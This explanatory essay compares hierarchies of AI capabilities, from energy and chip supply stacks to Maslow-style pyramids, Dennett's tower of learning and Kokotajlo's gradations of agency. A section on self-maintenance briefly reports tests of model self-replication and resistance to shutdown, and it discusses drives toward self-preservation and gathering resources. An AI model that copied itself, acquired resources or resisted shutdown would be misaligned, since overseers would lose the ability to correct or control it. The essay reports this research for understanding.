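# Hierarchies of AI capabilities, from infrastructure to self-modelling, and how they are built

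## What a ladder of AI capabilities claims

A hierarchy of AI capabilities ranks, from lowest to highest, what AI systems can do and what they need to work at all. Computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and contributors to internet forums have drawn up many of these ladders, most of them similar. Power and hardware are at the bottom. Above them comes reacting to the surroundings, then learning from experience, remembering, planning, modelling others (predicting what other agents know and will do) and, at or near the top, modelling oneself. People use these ladders to describe how far AI has come, choose what to build next and judge how dangerous a system might be.

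All of these uses depend on the meaning of "above". If planning stands above memory, that could mean that planning contains memory, that nobody can build a planner without memory, that memory came first, that planning is harder, or that planning matters more. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, but a drawing of stacked boxes doesn't show which one its author meant.

### Capabilities, rungs and profiles

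A capability is something a system can do reliably under stated conditions, and a test has to show it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026), a paper on how language models come to reason, starts from the probability that a model solves a given task. Below a very low threshold, the model effectively never solves it. Above a second, much higher threshold, the paper counts the task as within the model's capability. Between the two thresholds, the model sometimes succeeds, but a single success is weak evidence of capability because it may be a lucky guess.

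A single failure is weak evidence too. The question's wording may have been ambiguous, the model's output varies from run to run, and the program that reads the answers can make mistakes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items.

Test conditions matter as much as the score. For a model to count as having a capability, *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires its average score to stay above a baseline across a range of questions and prompts, even when either changes slightly. Many models have failed this requirement. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a word problem about a boy who picks kiwis on three days, to which testers added the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were rather small. In 2025, researchers from Apple found that every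 model they tried did substantially worse on problems with such additions. Those models could solve word problems without irrelevant details, which is a narrower capability than solving word problems in general. *The Master Key Hypothesis* also separates latent capabilities, which the right prompt can bring out, from absent ones, which a model gets only through more training. A tester who never finds the right prompt will record a latent capability as absent.

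A rung is one place on a ladder, while a profile records every capability a system has. Educational testing has developed the idea of a profile. In *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, Doignon and Falmagne (2015) complain that a standardised test sorts students into a few dozen ordered categories, which is too coarse to be useful. They want an assessment to identify the exact set of problem types a student has mastered. The complaint applies with more force to AI, whose abilities are so uneven that writers call them "jagged". Some ladders compress the profile into a number (ConsScale, a scale for machine consciousness, has a formula for this), but a single rung fully describes a system only if the system has every capability up to that rung and none beyond it.

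### Five relations behind one word

Inclusion means that the lower capability is part of the higher one. For example, anyone who can juggle on a unicycle can ride a unicycle. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) orders kinds of intelligence this way ("explorting" blends "exploring" and "exploiting"). It defines "immediate intelligence" as the ability to choose the best action here and now, and "cumulative intelligence" as immediate intelligence plus lifelong learning. Anything with cumulative intelligence must therefore have immediate intelligence, but this follows from the definitions, so we learn nothing from it about how any actual system works.

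Enabling dependence is a fact about systems. It means that nobody can build or run the higher capability without the lower one. An electric lift stops in a power cut, although lifts in general do not need electricity and some have run on water pressure. Likewise, a language model produces nothing without chips and electricity.

Dependence between two capabilities is harder to establish, and the natural test is to interfere with the lower one. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that take in images as well as text, measures performance on a task with nothing added, with the correct results of the task's prerequisites supplied, and with false results supplied. Suppose the task is to find how much taller one bar in a chart is than another, and the prerequisite is reading the axis. If the score rises sharply when the model is given the correct axis values, poor axis reading was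 limiting its performance. If false values lower the score below the baseline, they are misleading the model. Either result shows that the prerequisite affects this model's performance, but it would take much more evidence to show that no system could do the task without it.

Order of acquisition means that the lower capability appears first, whether in evolution, in childhood, in training or in the history of the field. The *WHO Motor Development Study* (2006) followed 816 children in five countries through six milestones, from sitting unsupported to walking alone. About 90% of them reached five of the milestones in a common sequence. Children begin to crawl on hands and knees from 5.2 months and to walk alone from 8.2 months, but they can learn to walk without crawling this way first. In the study, 4.3% of the children never crawled on hands and knees, and most of these must have walked,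 since the study estimates that 99% of children walk alone by 17.6 months. Similarly, a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, years before programs could reliably tell cats from dogs in photographs, but recognising a cat does not require the ability to play chess.

If a ladder ranks capabilities by difficulty, fewer systems manage the higher capability, or they manage it less well. A system can still have the higher capability without the lower one, just as many marathon runners can't drive, even though fewer people can run a marathon than drive a car. The order of difficulty can also differ between people and machines. The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 wrote passable essays but miscounted the letters in a word, which people find easier than writing an essay. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, sorts learning machines into eight tiers by a roughly similar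 rule. Under this rule, one machine is more powerful than another if it can learn, in a reasonable time, some tasks that the other cannot. Taken literally, this allows two machines each to be more powerful than the other, if each can learn something the other cannot. A ranking needs a stricter condition, such as requiring the higher machine to learn everything the lower one can and something more.

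An order of stakes ranks capabilities by autonomy, risk or value, so a higher rung doesn't necessarily take more skill. For example, a program that drafts payments and one that sends them may run the same model, but the one that sends them ranks higher on any ladder of autonomy. The only difference between them may be one permission in the settings.

An order of acquisition, difficulty or stakes does not imply inclusion or enabling dependence, as the examples of the non-crawlers, the runners without licences and the two signatures show. But if planning requires memory, then no system plans before it can remember, and at least as many systems remember as plan. Observing the opposite order can therefore refute a dependence. Observing the expected order cannot establish one, because two unrelated capabilities will also appear in a steady order if both improve as models grow and one has an easier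 test.

Philosophers of science face the same problem when they talk about "levels". *Defending Levels*, a conference abstract, reports "systematic failures of entailment" between different uses of the word. It argues for keeping the word but asking each time which items the speaker is sorting, what makes one higher than another, and what puts two at the same level. Most ladders of AI capability clearly identify the items being sorted, but far fewer include a criterion for placing one above another.

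### What a ladder rules out

A total order ranks every pair of capabilities: of any two, one stands above the other. A partial order may leave some pairs unranked. It still has to be consistent, so if learning stands above reacting and planning above learning, planning stands above reacting, and no two different capabilities can each stand above the other. (The magazine's rule for learning machines breaks that last condition.)

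The difference shows up in a count. Take four rungs, reacting, learning, remembering and planning, and suppose that a system either has each capability or lacks it. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible profiles. A strict ladder is a total order in which each rung requires all the rungs below it, and it permits only five of the 16:

- none of the four
- reacting
- reacting and learning
- reacting, learning and remembering
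- all four

The other 11 profiles, such as planning without memory, are forbidden. In general, a strict ladder of *n* rungs permits *n* + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible profiles, so the seven-rung ladder from power and hardware to self-modelling permits eight of 128.

A strict ladder is informative because it rules out many combinations of capabilities. Doignon and Falmagne call the arrangement in which every combination may occur "trivial and uninteresting", since it leaves the items with no organisation. Some typologies explicitly claim no more than this. *A functional typology of cognitive capabilities interactive*, for example, warns readers not to take its seven "rings" for a developmental ladder. Unlike these typologies, a strict ladder can be refuted by a single system that has a higher capability but lacks a lower one. The system must show the higher capability by more than a lucky guess, and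 the lower one must be absent rather than latent.

Partial orders fall in between. One such order has reacting at the bottom, learning and remembering side by side above it, and planning above both. It permits six profiles, because a system may now react and remember without learning. Doignon and Falmagne restate a theorem that the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff published in 1937, which says that each partial order on a set of items matches exactly one family of permitted profiles. Choosing an order therefore also determines which profiles are permitted.

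Some dependences fit neither kind of order. Doignon and Falmagne give an example with ten problem types from beginning algebra. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of mastered types, 34 are permitted. Before graphing a line from its equation, a student must have mastered plotting points and three arithmetic skills. The student must also have mastered either graphing integer functions, or both multiplying binomials and dividing expressions that contain exponents. A diagram with one fixed set of prerequisites for each item cannot show these alternatives. This may be the most useful idea in their theory for AI, since a machine could reach a capability by a route that no animal takes.

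How strongly a forbidden profile counts against a ladder also depends on which relation the ladder's author meant. If the relation is inclusion, an apparent counterexample shows only that a test was faulty or a definition loose. If it is enabling dependence, the profile refutes the ladder. An order of acquisition is a claim about history, so a snapshot of a finished system is weak evidence against it. An order of difficulty allows some exceptions, and statistical measures can be used to judge how many are too many. An order of stakes rules out no profile. Authors who leave the relation unstated can switch readings whenever a counterexample turns up, which leaves their ladder claiming very little.

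### Why the order can hold for a robot and fail for a language model

An enabling dependence that holds in one class of systems may not hold in another. Rodney Brooks's *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986) describes a controller built in layers. Brooks lists eight "levels of competence", from lowest to highest: avoiding contact with objects, wandering without hitting things, exploring, building a map, noticing changes, reasoning about the world to perform tasks, carrying out plans to change the world, and reasoning about how objects behave in order to modify those plans. Higher layers can suppress the outputs of lower ones, but the lower layers keep working as engineers add new ones above them. The higher layers depend on the lower ones because Brooks designed the robot that way. Without the layer that avoids contact, the robot would run into walls as it explored. Animals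 face a similar constraint for a different reason, since an animal that cannot feed itself or escape predators does not live long enough to plan.

A language model that handles only text has no body to protect, but it can write a sensible plan for clearing a room without ever having steered round a chair. How it acquired this ability explains most of the odd combinations of capabilities in current AI.

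A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text split into tokens (words and pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. A sampling procedure turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token and adds it to the text, and then the function runs again. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters so that the actual next token scores higher. Most of that text was written by people who could already see, remember and plan. A model that predicts their writing well learns much about how planning appears in text, without going through the stages that led people to plan.

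Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Developers use this stage to get models to follow instructions and to solve problems in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it creates new skills or sharpens existing ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* frames the question as whether this training can make a model reliable at tasks it never got right before, or only at tasks it sometimes got right.

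Finally, developers use ordinary software to connect the model to tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code, give it files for notes, and run it in a loop so that it can act, receive the result and act again. People usually call the whole system an agent. The model's parameters normally stay fixed throughout. Rosenbloom defines pretraining as learning that finishes before "real" performance begins, and considers it only an approximation to lifelong learning.

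A bare model can therefore plan a journey in detail and retain nothing of it once the conversation is over. Memory across conversations, which the typical ladder puts below planning, is added later as a separate component. Whether that makes planning without memory a genuine forbidden profile depends on two choices. The first is whether the text of the current conversation counts as memory, in which case the bare model has some. The second is whether the notes file counts as part of the system, in which case the agent has much more. Anyone applying a ladder to a real case has to make both choices first, and different authors make them differently.

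Readers have noticed that these ladders don't line up well. In a 2025 forum discussion of a new typology of natural and artificial beings, one commenter compared it with the seven-layer model of computer networking and the schemes of several systems theorists, and said that "we almost need a meta-taxonomy" of layered models. The commenter expected a comparative study to find several distinct schemas underlying the many lists, and possibly a single largest one.

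## Stacks that begin with energy, hardware and code

Many hierarchies start with energy, hardware or code, but for different reasons. Some list what suppliers must deliver before an AI system can run. Some adapt Maslow's pyramid of human needs, replacing food with electricity. Others describe what a mind consists of. The reason determines whether the ability of an AI system to look after its own hardware comes first in the hierarchy or among the last.

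### Supply stacks

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs chips for AI. Huang (2026), in *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, divides the AI industry into five layers. From the bottom up, they are:

- energy
- chips, which turn energy into computation
- infrastructure, meaning land, power delivery, cooling, networking and the systems that make tens of thousands of processors work as one machine
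- models, including those for language, chemistry and biology
- applications, such as drug discovery platforms and self-driving cars

Each layer in these stacks needs the layers below it in order to run. An application that summarises legal documents stops working if its model goes offline, and the model goes offline if the data centre loses power. Huang calls energy the "binding constraint" on how much intelligence the whole system can produce. This is mainly a claim about quantity, since a company with twice the electricity can run about twice as many copies of a model, but the extra power doesn't make any copy better at law.

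The order of the middle layers is loose. In his keynote at GTC, Nvidia's conference, Huang mentioned infrastructure before chips (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026). Either order works, because chips need power delivery and cooling to run, and a data centre can't compute without chips. A partial order would put the two side by side.

Demand for AI applications increases demand for, and spending on, the layers below them. Huang gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that its Chinese developer released for anyone to download. He writes that more people built applications on it, which raised demand for the infrastructure, chips and energy underneath. He also writes that the industry still has to build trillions of dollars' worth of infrastructure. He may be right, but he has a financial interest in this claim because his company sells much of that infrastructure.

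A stack like this can show where a country or company is strong. Business Today's *Jensen Huang Breaks Down AI* (2025) reports a talk in which Huang said that the United States led in advanced chips and frontier models, while China had twice the energy capacity. But the stack can't rank AI systems by ability, because a spam filter and a model that proves theorems both need electricity, chips and buildings to house them. Huang notes that a self-driving car and a humanoid robot also share the same stack.

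In 2017 Monica Rogati, who advises companies on data science, drew up a different supply stack, the "AI hierarchy of needs", for companies that wanted AI before they were ready for it. The bottom layer is collecting data, for example by logging what customers do. The company then has to move and store the data reliably, explore and clean it, and define measures and label examples. Controlled experiments and simple learning algorithms come next, with deep learning and other advanced methods at the top. A shop that wants to predict which customers will leave needs records of customers who left. If half of those records are missing, the shop has to go back and fix the logging.

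Rogati warned companies not to spend a year finishing one layer before starting the next. At Jawbone, a maker of fitness trackers, her team built all the layers for sleep data first, then for steps, and later for food. The order therefore applies within each product, and a company can have advanced sleep predictions before it has any food data.

Today a shop can also rent a language model and get useful answers from it before collecting any data of its own. The model still depends on data, but its developer has already collected and cleaned an enormous amount of text, so the shop can skip those steps.

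### Pyramids copied from Maslow

The American psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed in 1943 that human needs form a hierarchy. Simply Psychology's *Maslow’s Hierarchy of Needs* lists the original five as physiological needs such as food and sleep, then safety, love and belonging, esteem, and self-actualisation, which means fulfilling one's potential. Maslow used the hierarchy to explain motivation. A starving person thinks mostly about food. Once that person has enough to eat, the next need becomes the main concern, and the same happens at each level.

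Maslow later wrote that the order was "not nearly as rigid" as he might have implied, and that most behaviour serves several needs at once. Later research supports the order, at best, as a tendency in what people attend to first. Simply Psychology describes a study in which Tay and Diener analysed survey answers from 60,865 people in 123 countries. People tended to focus most on basic needs when these were unmet, but they still benefited from friendship and respect at those times. Diener compared needs to vitamins, because people need all of them and each does some good without the others. In a 2015 study of homeless adults with serious mental illness, Derejko and colleagues found that those who still lacked basic necessities were often more likely to mention goals such as education or creative work.

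Machine versions of the pyramid go back to at least 2010, when the technology site TNW published one for robots under the title TNW's *Maslow’s hierarchy of Robot needs* (2010). A more recent blog post, *From Maslow to Machines*, contains a version that ChatGPT drafted:

| Rung | Maslow | ChatGPT's draft for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (bottom) | Physiological needs | Processing power, memory and energy |
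| 2 | Safety | Clean data, safe from tampering |
| 3 | Love and belonging | Connections to people and other systems |
| 4 | Esteem | Learning and optimisation |
| 5 (top) | Self-actualisation | Alignment and purpose |

The post's human author would move alignment and purpose from fifth place to second, because otherwise the other levels "could develop in hostile directions". That risk is a good reason to work on alignment early, but it doesn't show that a system needs a purpose before it can connect to a network. A better technical argument for the move is that training needs some goal against which to score a model's attempts, so a system can hardly learn before it has any goal.

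Other versions of Maslow's pyramid change whose needs it ranks. In *For a hypothetical Maslow's Hierarchy of Needs tailored to #ArtificialIntelligence*, a discussion among managers on the website of the research firm Gartner, an IT director listed what a business needs from AI, as Rogati's hierarchy does. The director put the availability of data at the bottom and replaced esteem with the ability to fine-tune a pretrained model for business uses.

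A hierarchy that ends in self-modelling resembles Maslow's pyramid, which also has a "self" at the top, but a self-model is information about oneself, whereas self-actualisation means fulfilling one's potential. Someone can know exactly how good a pianist they are and never play. Replacing self-actualisation with a self-model also replaces a need with a capability, so Maslow's reasons for the order don't carry over. Some authors don't put the self-model near the top. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists 23 constraints on general intelligence and places the self-model at the computational level, with normative and institutional constraints at the top.

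The bigger problem is that the analogy only fits a system with needs of its own. Hunger makes a person look for food, but when a data centre runs short of power, the language model running there does nothing about it and usually has no information that anything is wrong. The operator needs the power and contacts the electricity company.

On one view, a machine's needs follow from its goals. *Evaluating Human Drives and Needs for a Safe Motivational System*, by Waser, links Maslow's needs to drives such as self-preservation and collecting resources. Waser follows the AI researcher Steve Omohundro in holding that these drives help with almost any goal. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems would therefore have a reason to secure its electricity, even if nobody programmed it to do so. To act on that reason, the machine must also represent the fact that it runs on electricity and be able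 to affect the supply.

Another answer is to build needs into the system. *AGI and Reflexivity* (2016) reports a proposal by the AI researcher Joscha Bach to derive a system's goals from its needs. These include needs of existence (computation, energy and cooling), social needs and a need for new knowledge. A shortfall in any of them creates a goal with a higher or lower priority.

Designs of this kind don't need a pyramid like Maslow's, and the two described here are closer to Diener's vitamins. Kolonin and Krykov (2026), in *Computational Concept of the Psyche*, represent an agent's needs as a vector, a list of numbers giving the strength of each need. When no current need is pressing, their agent works on needs it expects to have later, as a person might shop for dinner after lunch. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes an agent that chooses between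 courses of action by a single score, but computes that score from a model that keeps the needs separate and requires the agent to meet each one, so plenty of water doesn't make up for having no food.

### Levels of organisation

In some stacks, each layer consists of the one below, as organs consist of tissues and tissues of cells. An influential early example for AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, describes five levels:

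- code and data structures, which correspond to neurons in people
- sensory modalities, such as sight and hearing
- concepts, which a mind abstracts from experience and stores for reuse
- thoughts, which combine concepts into structures that a mind uses once
- deliberation, meaning sequences of thoughts that explain, predict, plan or design

For example, someone who has seen enough red things forms the concept "red". They can then apply it to a mental image of grass and picture red grass, which is a thought. Planning a garden might involve a series of such thoughts.

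Yudkowsky considered the most damaging mistake in AI to be building a high-level process without the levels underneath. In his example, researchers who don't know how a processor adds two 32-bit numbers (numbers written with 32 ones and zeros) try to build a program that knows arithmetic by listing every sum. Each number has 2³² possible values, so the list needs 2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ entries, or about 18 billion billion. A processor needs only a few rules for adding single digits and carrying. The researchers would probably conclude that arithmetic takes a vast amount of common-sense knowledge, when they had left out a level.

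Yudkowsky expected a successful AI project to start with a primitive version of the whole system and improve it, instead of completing one level at a time, for example by perfecting vision before adding thought. His reason was that evolution has no foresight, so each part of the human mind had to be useful before general intelligence existed, whereas a human designer can plan several parts together. He also warned that having five layers was "necessary but not sufficient", since they had to be the right five.

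Language models are a hard case for the second level. Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to leave out the senses, partly because early AI researchers had tried it and failed. Their programs stored knowledge as a network of links between words. He wrote that if someone replaced every word in such a network with a random name, nobody could work out whether G0025 had meant "hamburger" or "chair". A language model also receives its tokens as arbitrary numbers, as uninformative as G0025. Yet after training on enough text, without any images, it uses the token for "hamburger" sensibly.

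In Yudkowsky's defence, he wanted AI systems to learn their concepts from a mass of experience instead of having programmers write them in, which is roughly what pretraining does. He also allowed that an AI might use different modalities from ours, and text may count as one. But if it does, it is hard to think of a learning system that lacks the second level, so the claim that AI needs that level rules out almost nothing.

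His warning about missing levels does fit one well-known failure, in which chatbots miscounted the letters in words. The chatbots received text as tokens and had no direct access to the letters inside each token, rather like the researchers who treated 13 as an opaque symbol instead of a row of binary digits. The failure was narrow, however, and the models could still write essays.

Michael Timothy Bennett's Stack Theory concerns how freely each layer can adapt. *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2024) starts from ordinary computing, in which a model runs on a software library, the library on a platform for programming graphics chips, and the platform on the chip. Anything that happens in the model depends on something happening on the chip. Bennett then asks at which of these layers the system can change what it does in response to events. He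 uses the term "delegation" for how far down the stack this adaptation reaches.

In most AI systems, only the software can adapt. The chip's instruction set and circuits stay as the manufacturer made them, even when the work is spread over more chips. A graphics chip unplugged from a cluster doesn't continue to pursue the cluster's goals. Animals adapt at much lower levels, because their cells and organs respond to their own surroundings and pursue their own goals.

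Bennett formalises this by treating each layer's behaviour as a policy, a rule that maps inputs to outputs. Several policies can fit everything a system has met so far, and the "weakest" of them leaves open the greatest variety of future behaviour. Suppose a robot has always got past a chair by going left. "Go left" and "go round either side" both fit its history, but the second is weaker, and it is more useful when there is a dog on the left. Under Bennett's main theorem, the Law of the Stack, the adaptability of one layer can't exceed a limit set by the weakness of the policy in the layer below. If the robot's motor controller only allows left turns, no planner above it can take the robot round to the right.

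The same approach covers parts that work together. Say one robot can follow plans A, B or C, and its partner can follow B, C or D. The plans open to the pair are those on both lists:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

If an order from above restricts the first robot to plan A, the overlap is empty. The robots can no longer act as a pair, although each can still act alone. Bennett compares this to cancer, in which cells stop working as part of the body, but says this is only an analogy.

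The theorem is about a formal model, so it applies to real systems only to the extent that they fit the model. To support the fit, Bennett gives examples such as drone swarms that survive the loss of any one drone and armies that let junior officers make decisions, but he describes these as thought experiments that build intuition, not as empirical proof. His claim that living things are more intelligent than current AI also depends on defining intelligence by how little data and energy a system needs to adapt. Someone who measures intelligence by the range of problems a system solves could accept the theorem but reject this claim.

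The Law of the Stack also sets a limit, but it doesn't show how close a system is to that limit. The top of the stack can have plenty of room to improve while everything below stays fixed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared AI agents with and without elaborate supporting software on a set of programming problems. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best supporting software raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024, without any retraining of models or redesign of chips.

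### Depending on infrastructure and managing it

"Energy" at the lowest level of a stack can mean that a system needs electricity or that it can get its own. Every AI system needs electricity, so the first meaning is a condition that all running systems meet and can't be used to distinguish them. Getting and maintaining a supply of electricity is a capability, and no current system has more than a small part of it.

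The University of Southampton's *AI Taxonomy* puts electrical hardware and a robot's decision to recharge at opposite ends of its five layers, which are, from bottom to top, physical, functional, computational, semantic and agency. The physical layer contains the materials and devices that make computation possible. The agency layer includes a robot's decision to "stop everything and go recharge", along with moral decisions.

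That placement gives recharging slightly too much credit. A robot vacuum cleaner follows a simple rule to return to its dock when the battery is low, but somebody else built the dock, pays the electricity bill and replaces the battery when it wears out. A machine that took over all of this would have to obtain money, order parts, deal with suppliers and carry out repairs. It would need planning, memory and some ability to predict what people will do. Most ladders place these abilities well above the bottom, so full self-maintenance would be one of the last capabilities to arrive.

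Some researchers think this is backwards. *AGI Needs Hunger*, a 2026 position paper, points out that all living things have to keep finding energy to stay alive, and that their thinking developed to help them do so. Current AI systems pursue goals that people give them and are under no pressure of their own to persist. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence will need an equivalent of this pressure, an "artificial hunger", to have real agency, direct its own learning and become conscious. Macrine (2026), in *Beyond the Engine*, likewise observes that language models have no intrinsic stake in their own survival. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, compares living and algorithmic systems and concludes that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't become so.

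Language models already reason and plan well while people keep them running. *AGI Needs Hunger* grants this in its first sentence, and Macrine calls the models' reasoning remarkable. This is a serious problem for putting self-maintenance on the bottom rung of a strict ladder of capabilities, because no system on such a ladder could plan without maintaining itself. The metabolic argument is left with its claim about agency, self-directed learning and consciousness. If "real agency" means acting to keep oneself going, then it requires self-maintenance by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The claim about learning is more interesting because someone could test it by comparing otherwise identical systems with and without an energy supply that they have to earn.

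Li makes a first attempt at something similar in *Metabolic Self-Organization*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Li gives a small language model a limited energy budget that it uses up as it produces tokens, and hypothesises that this vulnerability can bring about agency. A sceptic could object that the budget is a rule imposed from outside, like the goals the model already had, though a supporter could answer that evolution also gave animals their hunger from outside.

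Self-maintenance and intelligence may not belong in one hierarchy, since each may be possible without the other. In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini argues that digital systems could develop the agency of living things without being highly intelligent, and that this is a more likely and nearer threat than superintelligence. Bacteria feed and reproduce without planning, whereas language models can plan but don't maintain themselves.

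*The Start Button Problem* (2025) takes a stricter position, arguing that no program can start without outside input, so whatever it does afterwards is only the execution of that input. It also notes that an early test of GPT-4 found no sign that the model could copy itself or resist shutdown, and explains this by saying that only living organisms have shown true agency. The first argument would also rule out human agency, because no baby starts itself either. GPT-4's failure now looks more like a lack of skill than a limit on what programs can do, since AISI reports that models' success rates on component skills of self-replication, in controlled settings, rose from under 5% to over 60% between 2023 and 2025.

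These results cover only parts of the job. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute's judgement that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. AISI also had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. The metabolic argument would lead us to expect this from systems without hunger, but we would equally expect it from systems busy with the tasks people have given them.

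## Ladders of learning and choice

Some ladders rank systems by what produces their behaviour, leaving out energy and hardware. For example, a moth flies towards a lamp by inborn reflex, a dog sits because sitting has earned it biscuits, and a chess player moves a knight after thinking through the likely replies. A philosopher devised one such ladder to explain how minds evolved, an AI forecaster adapted it to algorithms in general, and two computer scientists separately ranked machines by what they can learn.

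### A tower of trial and error

In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) describes several ways of adapting as versions of one process of generating candidates, testing them, and keeping the ones that pass. He arranges these versions as the floors of a "Tower of Generate-and-Test".

Darwinian creatures are on the ground floor. Mutation and the mixing of genes generate different organisms, and those that survive and reproduce pass the test. A creature that is only Darwinian can't learn. If its inborn attraction to light takes it into a flame, it dies, and the species can improve only through natural selection over many generations.

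Skinnerian creatures (after the psychologist B. F. Skinner) try different actions during their lives and repeat those that bring a reward. They still inherit the wiring that determines what counts as a reward. Dennett notes in *Kinds of Minds* (1996) that an animal born with reward and punishment swapped would be doomed.

Popperian creatures (after the philosopher Karl Popper) test actions in their heads first, so they can reject a dangerous one without trying it. This requires an "inner environment" that contains information about the outside world. It doesn't have to be a replica, since someone can know that a hot stove burns without anything in their head being hot. Dennett compares pilots who train in a flight simulator with pilots who only read a book about emergencies. Reading the book may not work as well, but it is much better than learning by trial and error in the air.

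Gregorian creatures (named after the psychologist Richard Gregory) also think with tools that others have designed, especially words. Similarly, someone with a pair of scissors can cut cloth neatly without inventing scissors. Dennett adds science as a further level, where people deliberately generate and test ideas and make their mistakes in public so that others can correct them.

The floors are nested. Dennett calls Skinnerian creatures a "subset" of Darwinian ones and Gregorian creatures a "sub-sub-subset". Humans belong to all four groups, because we have inherited reflexes, form habits through reward, think before acting and use words.

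Machines don't fit this nesting. A program that learns chess from its wins and losses looks Skinnerian, but it has no genes or parents. To place it in the tower, one must either leave out the lowest level, natural selection, or count engineers' choices between designs as a kind of natural selection.

Dennett never offered the tower as an exact history. In *Kinds of Minds* he writes that different lineages probably took the steps in overlapping ways. In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), a reply to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, he calls the four creatures "cartoons or caricatures" and admits that he skimped on how one kind could evolve into the next. He suggests that there are creatures in between. For example, a rat that vomits after eating a new food will avoid that food from then on, even if the real cause was a drug injected by an experimenter. The rat hasn't reasoned about the food,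 but it also doesn't need a long series of bad meals to learn to avoid it.

### Where the tower stops being a tower

If the floors are nested, no animal should have a higher ability while lacking a lower one. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018) compares this prediction with what biologists know about animal learning.

He first adds "Humean" creatures (after the philosopher David Hume), which learn that one event predicts another. This is classical conditioning, and the standard example is Pavlov's dogs, which learned that a bell meant food. It differs from learning through reward. An animal with only this ability could learn to expect food whenever a lever goes down, but that would give it no reason to press the lever.

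Godfrey-Smith uses a 2013 review of learning in invertebrates by Perry, Barron and Cheng. Researchers have found classical conditioning in most main animal groups, including a worm with only 302 neurons. They have found fewer animals that learn from the results of their own actions, among them bees, crabs and crickets. Spiders and wasps can be classically conditioned, but the review lists no case of either learning from reward. Taken at face value, the evidence fits a tower in which every Skinnerian creature is also Humean, but not the other way round.

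Some of the gaps may not be real, because experimenters can choose the wrong stimulus and journals rarely publish failures. Godfrey-Smith also sees no reason in principle why an animal couldn't learn from reward without classical conditioning. Classical conditioning, the simpler kind of learning, may be so easy to evolve and so useful that no animal lacks it. In that case, the nesting would be a fact about animals on Earth, and engineers could build systems without it.

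Above the Skinnerian level, the order of the levels no longer holds. Bees trained to choose the larger of two shapes will choose the larger of a new pair, even when the smaller one looks more like the shape they learned to pick. They also navigate with something like a map and show a form of imitation, but they may lack a rich understanding of cause and effect.

A Humean creature that sees the wind shake a branch until fruit falls will expect fruit the next time it is windy, while a creature that understands causes may realise that it can shake the branch itself. In a laboratory version of this problem, two-year-old children found the new action, but New Caledonian crows didn't.

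Learning from others doesn't have to come after planning either. Red-footed tortoises and stingrays can imitate, and octopuses possibly can too, although none of these animals is very social. Godfrey-Smith therefore draws a tower up to the Skinnerian floor and a network above it, in which abstraction, causal reasoning, imitation and mental maps are separate paths that can later rejoin. In the terms used earlier for ladders, he replaces the upper half of a total order with something looser than a partial order.

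Godfrey-Smith also objects to how Dennett uses "Popperian". In *Kinds of Minds*, mammals, birds, reptiles, fish and even many invertebrates qualify, because they use information about their surroundings to sort their options before acting. Godfrey-Smith replies that classical conditioning would already meet this standard, so the Popperian floor would add nothing. He would require an animal to work out an action's consequences internally, and it isn't clear that any animals except humans do this.

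### Six levels, from reflex to choosing how to think

Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Agency*, a series of forum posts, includes a longer ladder inspired by Dennett and titled "Gradations of Agency". It ranks families of algorithms, so it applies to animals and machines alike. Suppose a forager wants berries from a wood where a bear also feeds. At each level, she decides what to do in a different way:

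1. **Do what worked for your ancestors.** She goes towards the smell of ripe fruit and backs away from growling, because ancestors who reacted like this survived.
2. **Do what worked for you.** She tries several patches. She finds berries at one and meets the bear at another, so she goes back to the first. This typically takes some memory and a signal that marks results as good or bad.
3. **Do what worked for things similar to you in similar situations.** She sees another forager come back from the stream with a full basket and goes there herself. She has to judge who is similar enough to copy, since a bird may thrive on berries that would poison her.
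4. **Do what worked in your head when you imagined various plans.** She imagines approaching the patch with the wind behind her and realises that the bear would smell her. She takes the other side, although she has never seen anyone go that way.
5. **Learn your ways of thinking from experience.** Up to this point, something fixed has determined how many plans she considers and for how long. Now she can adjust this. After losing an afternoon to comparing routes, she compares only two, and on familiar paths she relies on habit.
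6. **Learn your ways of thinking from imitation and imagined experience.** She copies a friend who always picks an escape route before thinking about food. Or she imagines how comparing only two routes would turn out if there were two bears, and decides to compare more.

Kokotajlo claims that each level takes more computation than the one below and is more powerful and general "if done right". He calls the hierarchy loose and doesn't claim that it is the best way to divide up algorithms or that nothing lies above level 6. He expects real systems to switch between levels, because imagining every possible consequence of brushing one's teeth, for example, would waste effort.

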